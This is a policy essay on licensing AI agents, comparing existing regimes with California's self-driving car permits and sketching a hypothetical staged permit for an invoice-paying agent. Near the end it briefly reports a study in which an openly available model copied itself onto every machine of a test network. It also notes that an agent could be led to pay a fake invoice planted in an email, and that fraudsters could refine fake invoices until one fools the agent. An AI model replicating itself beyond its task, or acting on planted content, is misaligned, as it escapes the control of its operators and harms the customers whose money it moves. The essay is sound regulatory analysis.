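No U.S. federal law requires a license to release an AI model or agent. The Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments, and in November 2026 the president told foreign leaders that the country opposed robust regulation, according to Bloomberg. Under the White House accord on AI signed that September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reports. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before those standards are settled, so the audits could vary widely.

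Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. All four can also publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

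This access could reveal more than anything California's DMV gets from car companies. An evaluator who can talk to engineers and read internal records might notice that a company has changed how it counts interventions. But evaluators can only publish their findings. They can't halt a release or limit what an agent does, and the companies could presumably decline to renew their access.

Developers also stage access on their own. Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos 5.2. This is a little like a permit with a restricted scope, but Anthropic writes the conditions, judges the applicants and profits from approving them, and a rejected applicant can try a competitor.

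Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, decide which actions need human approval, and introduce agents gradually while testing and monitoring them. These steps are close to what a staged permit would require, but they are voluntary, and companies don't have to report to the government whether they followed them or what went wrong.

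### How the regimes compare with California's car rules

Only Utah combines stages, scope limits and a formal way to move a company back to an earlier stage, and it does so for just a handful of products. The rules that cover the most widely used agents mostly require reports of rare disasters or leave supervision to the developer.

| Regime | Stage gates | Scope limits | Event reports | Public data | Graded sanctions |
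|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's car rules | Permits with minimum test miles | Approved area, roads, speeds and weather | Crashes, stranded cars, system failures and others | Partial; no clear duty to publish the new reports | Restriction, suspension, revocation |
| Utah's AI prescribing pilots | Doctor review before, after, then by sample | Listed drugs, conditions and patients | Monthly; severe events within 24 hours in newer pilots | Agreements and some results | Return to full review, changed terms, termination |
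| SB 53 | None | None | Critical safety incidents | Yearly anonymous summary | Fines |
| RAISE Act | None | None | Serious safety incidents | Yearly report | Fines, higher for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Assessment before sale, but no stages | Developer's stated purpose | Serious incidents | Register of many systems, not their incidents | Correction, restriction, withdrawal, fines |
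| White House accord | None | None | No public reporting scheme | No set requirement | None |
| Embedded evaluators | None | Agreed scope of the evaluators' work | Evaluators' own findings | Published reports, with redactions | None |
| Company-restricted release | Set by the developer | Set by the developer | Set by the developer | Set by the developer | Loss of access |
| Singapore's agent framework | Gradual rollout, advised | Limits on tools and access, advised | None required | None required | None |

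## What would a staged permit for software agents look like, and what speaks against it?

No government licenses general-purpose software agents in stages, but a regulator could build a staged permit from existing rules, mainly California's for self-driving cars and Utah's for prescribing. Payments make a good example. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, an article by the British law firm Ashfords, describes an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order. Suppose a company sells an agent like this to small businesses and needs a permit before the agent can use its customers' bank accounts. This permit is an illustration with invented numbers, not a recommendation.

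It is also an easy case. An invoice has a correct amount and recipient, and the bank keeps its own record of each payment and can sometimes get the money back. A permit for a coding agent would be much harder to write, because a bug may not show up for months.

### Three stages of supervision

The company first tests its agent on made-up invoices, with no access to real money. It then moves through three stages.

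| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Every payment, before it goes out | A random 10%, within a day | A random 1%, within a week |
| Customers allowed | 500 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Largest payment | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Payments a month, at 20 per customer | 10,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Minimum time in stage | 3 months | 6 months | No minimum |
| Needed to advance | At most 4 wrong payments in 10,000 | At most 4 wrong payments in 100,000 reviewed | Not applicable |

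Published proposals are similar. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for companies that use agents, has five readiness levels, which run from a sandbox, through human approval of every action, to approved workflows under continuous monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing agents, based on how autonomous an agent is and how sensitive its work is.

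A human reviewer can do the safety driver's job for an agent, but the job is very different. A safety driver feels the car swerve and has a personal reason to stop it. Someone checking their thousandth correct invoice has neither advantage and may start approving payments out of habit. The company would therefore add fake incorrect payments to the reviewers' queue to estimate how many errors they miss. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 fakes and found four real errors, there were probably about five real errors in total. The reviewers would also have to work for the company, because if the business owner shared the job, each might assume that the other was checking. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former fighter pilot, saw accidents caused by this sort of confusion in military aircraft.

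Limits by territory don't transfer to software agents, since an agent can pay a supplier in any city. The permit has to limit other things, such as payment size, the number of customers and which recipients are approved. *AI-GRACE* (2026), another framework for companies, adds a limit on total exposure across simultaneous actions. Without one, a thousand payments could each be within the limit and together empty an account. A related proposal described by Blycha and colleagues would give each agent a "permission envelope" with spending limits, borrowing restrictions and an expiry date.

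### How good is good enough?

The payment permit sets a minimum amount of testing and, unlike California's car rules, a maximum failure rate. A payment counts as a failure if the amount or recipient is wrong, if it is a duplicate, or if the customer hadn't authorized it. Such payments count even if a reviewer stopped them.

With four wrong payments in 10,000, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about nine in 10,000, just under one in 1,000. An agent that makes an average of one error per 1,000 payments has about a 3% chance of passing, while one that averages one error per 5,000 has about a 95% chance.

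A company with a bad agent could still pass by trying repeatedly. In ten attempts, the one-in-1,000 agent would have about a one-in-four chance of passing at least once. The company would therefore have to announce each test period in advance and report failed attempts. Philip Koopman (2024), an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, says one way car companies can build trust is to state their release criteria in advance.

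Test volume can be used for payments as well as cars, and it probably works better for payments because reviewers can look up the right answer. It also gives a rule for growth. Stage 3 allows ten times as many customers as stage 2, but only if the evidence supports an error rate ten times lower, so the plausible worst case at the start of either stage is the same, about 200 wrong payments a month.

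One error rate isn't enough, though. Koopman warns against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups while the average improves, and the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026) abstract for one of his talks recommends treating safety as several constraints to meet instead of one risk to minimize. For payments, the regulator could set separate error limits for new suppliers and for invoices in other languages. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Developers could, for example, give the agent the same invoice ten times and check whether it always does the same thing.

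Fraud is harder to test for. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* points out that a fraudster now needs to fool only the AI, not the customer. If an agent resisted 300 test scams, the 3/n rule would put the success rate of scams below 1%, but only if later scams resembled the ones tested. A fraudster can keep changing a fake invoice until one version works, then send it to every customer. People who put traffic cones on robotaxis had to walk up to each car. The limits on payment size and new recipients would therefore protect customers from fraud more than the test results would.

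### Reports

The company would report three groups of events:

- within 24 hours, any fault that affects ten or more customers, any payment made after a customer withdrew permission, and any failure of a stop command
- within five days, any wrong payment that it hasn't recovered
- every month, the number of payments and the number of wrong ones that it stopped, made and recovered, broken down by size, new or known supplier, and software version

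Crash reporting would have to change for software agents, because outsiders can recognize a crash more easily than a wrong payment. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. The permit could require the company to give the bank a copy of each customer's instructions before the agent's first payment. If a customer later disputed a payment, the bank could check it against those instructions without relying on the company's logs. The drawback is that the bank would learn more about its customers' business.

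### What happens after an update

California lets companies update their software without a new application, but this practice should not carry over to software agents, because a new AI model could change an agent's behavior much more than a typical patch would.

Agents have an advantage here, because a company can run a new version on old invoices whose correct payments it already knows. Unlike a simulated cyclist, an old invoice doesn't have to react to the system being tested. An auditor would keep some invoices secret so that the company couldn't tune its agent to them. The new version would then handle 3,000 real payments, with a reviewer checking each one before it goes out. If none was wrong, the error rate would probably be below one in 1,000. If one was wrong, the trial would need about 4,700 payments in total to support the same conclusion.

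Reviewing 3,000 payments at a minute each takes 50 hours, which is practical once a month but not every day. Companies would therefore combine updates, which could delay useful fixes. To avoid that delay, an urgent security fix might go out immediately and be reviewed afterwards.

The company may not control the update if it built its agent on another developer's model, so it needs a contract that fixes the model version or gives it notice of changes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators can no longer assume the firms they supervise have this knowledge and control, since others in the supply chain hold much of it.

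An agent can also get worse without an update. In March 2023, a Cruise car rear-ended an articulated bus because its software had estimated the bus's position using the dimensions of an ordinary one. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings uses the crash to argue that maintaining an AI system is as important as building it. Invoices change too, so the agent would need retesting every few months even without an update.

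### Restrictions short of a ban

The DMV's power to restrict a company without suspending it could be applied to software agents almost unchanged. If fraudsters started sending invoices with altered bank details and the agent paid some of them, the regulator could limit the agent to accounts that each customer had paid before, much as the DMV barred driverless Waymos from freeways but not from other streets. The regulator could also lower the maximum payment, freeze the number of customers, or send one type of payment back to stage 1. It could still suspend a company that hid errors or couldn't control its agent.

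A bank can also stop payments much faster than a company can take its cars off the street. After the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, which automated trading is thought to have contributed to, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. A bank could similarly halt an agent's payments when those to new recipients suddenly increase.

At stage 3, the agent makes about 67,000 payments a day. If 30% of them went wrong, each at the maximum of $1,000, customers would lose about $20 million in a day. Stopping the agent within an hour would limit the loss to about $830,000. The breaker would rely on the bank's counts, so the company couldn't avoid it by calling an incident "moderate".

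### Who would hold the permit?

In this example, the deployer, the company that sells the payment service, would hold the permit because it chooses the customers, sets the limits and can switch the agent off. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith similarly writes in *Professor Bryant Walker Smith's Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, his 2026 reply to US senators, that the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles are the ones operating them. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) also recommends placing responsibility for robots with whoever controls them.

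In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman imagines a shuttle that stops when it can't tell whether a light is green and asks a remote worker. If the worker wrongly presses "go" and the shuttle hits someone, the worker seems responsible, as a driver would be. The company then changes the worker's job title from "operator" to "assistant" and says that only the AI drives. The technology is the same, but victims now have to sue over a defective product, which is harder and more expensive than suing over a negligent driver.

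In January 2024, a Waymo went through a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong command, and a moped rider fell, though nobody reported an injury. Koopman concludes that anyone whose advice is likely to affect safety by changing a vehicle's behavior should owe other road users a duty of care. A payment company could similarly call its reviewers "assistants" and blame the model for invoices the reviewers wrongly approved, but under the permit the company would be responsible whether the reviewers or the model made the mistake.

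In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell puts more responsibility on the user. An agent that can buy things would have a license tied to a verified person, who would answer for its mistakes much like a credit card holder. That seems reasonable if the user gave a bad instruction, but unfair if the agent misread a good one, since the user can't inspect or repair the model.

### What the car record suggests about licensing AI

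Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the federal agency NHTSA, draws the conclusion most favorable to permits. She wants agencies to define operating boundaries for AI systems, issue permits for operation within them, and stop deferring to industry when there are clear safety risks. She wrote this in 2023, when she also doubted that self-driving cars would be safer than human drivers. Waymo's injury record since then weakens that doubt, but its trouble with construction zones supports her warning that AI failures are hard to predict.

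In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber and find that the companies with better safety practices did better in the market. They think safety was a cause of this success, partly because losing its license was a big reason Cruise fell behind. They say regulation played "a small but helpful role", with several light-touch regulators and a constant threat of license revocation.

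Four companies are too few to prove this. Waymo also had a very rich parent company, and General Motors cited competition and cost when it closed its robotaxi business. But Narayanan and Kapoor usefully contrast self-driving cars with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and companies have felt less pressure to prevent it. Payment agents are closer to cars, because a wrong payment appears on a bank statement. An agent that gives slightly bad financial advice to a million people is closer to social media, so a permit that relies on reported errors would work much less well for it.

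They oppose requiring licenses to build or distribute powerful AI models, because they think this would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the market. If many products depend on one model, a single weakness can affect them all. But they support regulating how people use AI in particular sectors. A permit for moving customers' money is a rule of that kind, so their objection to model licenses doesn't directly apply to it.

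The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* draws a lesson nearly opposite to Cummings's. In 2017, Congress considered two bills that would have created a national framework for self-driving cars, and neither became law. The article argues that keeping the status quo may be as risky as moving ahead, or riskier. That argument is strong where the status quo kills people, as human driving does, but weaker for invoices, where delay mostly means extra staff time and late fees.

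### Copies, open models and agents without a fixed task

Agents differ from cars in ways that could make a permit unworkable. A company can start 10,000 copies in an afternoon, so a permit for each one would be pointless. Bovell suggests that a business with 100,000 agents shouldn't need a license for each. In the payment example, the deployer holds one permit for all its copies, with caps on total customers and payments. The caps limit how large a failure can get, but they don't prevent the copies from failing together.

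Open-weight models are a harder problem, since anyone can download and run them and their developer can't recall them. A company that uses one to offer a payment service is still the deployer and needs the permit. But if someone runs one at home to pay their own bills, the user and the deployer are the same person. A staged permit would make no sense there, and the bank's ordinary spending limits would have to replace it. The bank might not know an agent is involved, because the agent could log in as the account holder.

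The extreme case is an agent that nobody operates, because nobody would apply for its permit. Blycha and colleagues cite a study by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself onto all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials. The researchers had made each machine trivial to break into, so the result doesn't show that the model could do this on a well-defended network. Only computer security and the refusal of others to deal with such an agent could limit the damage.

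It's also unclear what to test when an agent has no fixed task. The same agent might book a flight, write a program and pay a supplier in one morning. A regulator could attach the permit to the action instead of the agent, so that only moving money would need one. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) similarly proposes assessing an AI system's suitability for each specific deployment. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead proposes requiring tests linked to standard levels of agency, with different limits for different industries.

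The developer would hold the payment permit if it built payments into its own general-purpose agent. If another company added a payment tool, that company would hold it. This leaves a gap, because the danger can come from a part of the agent that the permit doesn't cover. An agent that also reads email might find a fake invoice in a message and pay it, even though its payment tool passed every test. To catch this, the company would have to test payments with all of the agent's usual tools switched on.

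### Too few inspectors, too much delay

Cummings says US transportation departments, like the rest of government, don't have enough people who understand the technology deeply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also lists government resources among the weaknesses of the EU's AI Act in regulating agents. Kolt (2026) adds that ordinary monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

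In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes one option, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license competing private regulators whose methods meet them. Each AI company would choose one of these regulators and comply with its requirements.

For payments, the deployer would hold the permit and pay the inspector, so deployers could choose the most lenient one. To guard against this, Hadfield would have the government regulate the inspectors too and require them to keep showing that their methods achieve the required outcomes. This could work for wrong payments, because a bank can count them. It would be much harder for rare disasters, because even a careless inspector might go years without one.

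Permits can also favor large companies. If reviewing each payment takes a minute and labor costs $40 an hour, the reviews needed to leave stage 1 would cost about $6,700, and those for stage 2 about $67,000. A startup could probably afford that, but waiting nine months might put it out of business, while a bank could easily wait. The regulator could let small companies try out ideas by exempting deployers with fewer than, say, 50 customers, although a dishonest company might split itself into many tiny services to stay under the limit.

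Conflicting local rules would be worse for agents than for cars. A car is in one state at a time, but an agent's payment may involve a customer, a bank and a supplier in three different states. The deployer would therefore need a single national permit. Different agencies could still handle banking, privacy and consumer complaints, preserving the mix of regulators that Narayanan and Kapoor favor. But a company that failed in one country could apply in another unless regulators shared their findings.

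### Registration without a permit

Some proposals would only make agents identifiable. Hadfield compares this to registering a corporation, which tells people whom to sue and where to send the papers. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, as employers check that a new hire may legally work. The government could then effectively shut off an agent that broke the rules by revoking its registration. Used this way, registration starts to look like a permit without stages.

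Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, writing in AI Frontiers, propose a lighter version in which an agent would have a profile in a third-party registry and each business could decide how much of it to check, depending on the risk. They say this would need no new legislation. But voluntary checks are weakest against people who want to hide, unless most businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration, with incentives. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier, standard registration would give its deployer some legal protection, and full registration would require a bond to cover claims. Werbach expects the resulting information to support an insurance market without government mandates.

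A reader's comment on the AI Frontiers article objects that EU law already provides a way to identify a responsible party. A company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties. The reader concedes that this rule covers only high-risk systems and doesn't help one agent identify another.

Registration would probably add less for payments than for other uses, such as negotiating a contract with a stranger, because a bank already knows whose account the money came from. Registration would not show how often the agent makes mistakes in either case.

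### Liability, insurance and existing rules

A government could also skip permits and make companies pay for harm their agents cause. Under an existing doctrine, employers are liable for harm their employees cause at work, and *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could extend it to agents acting for designers or users. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, rejects a defense developers might raise when an agent injures someone, that nobody could have foreseen the particular mistake. It argues that this defense puts responsibility in the wrong place.

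Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes shifting liability from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. It draws on British law for self-driving cars, which moves liability away from the person in the car when the car drives itself. British law also has an insurer pay the victim quickly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The same arrangement would suit payments made by agents, because few people would sue over a missing $300.

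Insurance could also reward a company for making its agent more accurate, without a regulator setting a threshold. If the average invoice is $300 and the bank recovers nothing, an agent that gets one payment in 1,000 wrong causes an average loss of 30 cents per payment. At one error in 10,000, the average loss falls to three cents. An insurer that based its premiums on these losses would give the company a reason to improve the agent and to expand slowly. But the insurer would need much the same data as a regulator, and it would have little basis for pricing a rare failure that hit every customer at once.

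Liability applies after a loss, but engineering limits can prevent some losses. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that modern software engineering can control agents in ways that are arguably stronger than the law's discipline of human agents. They point to systems in which a separate server handles an agent's requests. A bank's server can refuse any payment above $1,000, whatever the agent tries to do. But it can't tell whether a $400 payment to a plausible supplier is wrong, so engineering limits would reduce the need for review without replacing it.

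Financial regulators may also arrive at something like a permit through existing rules. Under UK and EU law, payment firms must check a customer's identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone, when the customer starts an electronic payment. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that agents make this difficult because the customer may be asleep when the agent pays. In July 2026, the British government asked whether its rules on authentication, consent and liability should change for such payments.

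The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, is planning a framework to cover agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that, under the FCA's November 2026 guidance, some agent products may need authorization at launch and others may come under regulation as they develop. An update that lets an agent start moving money could therefore require its deployer to get authorization it didn't previously need.
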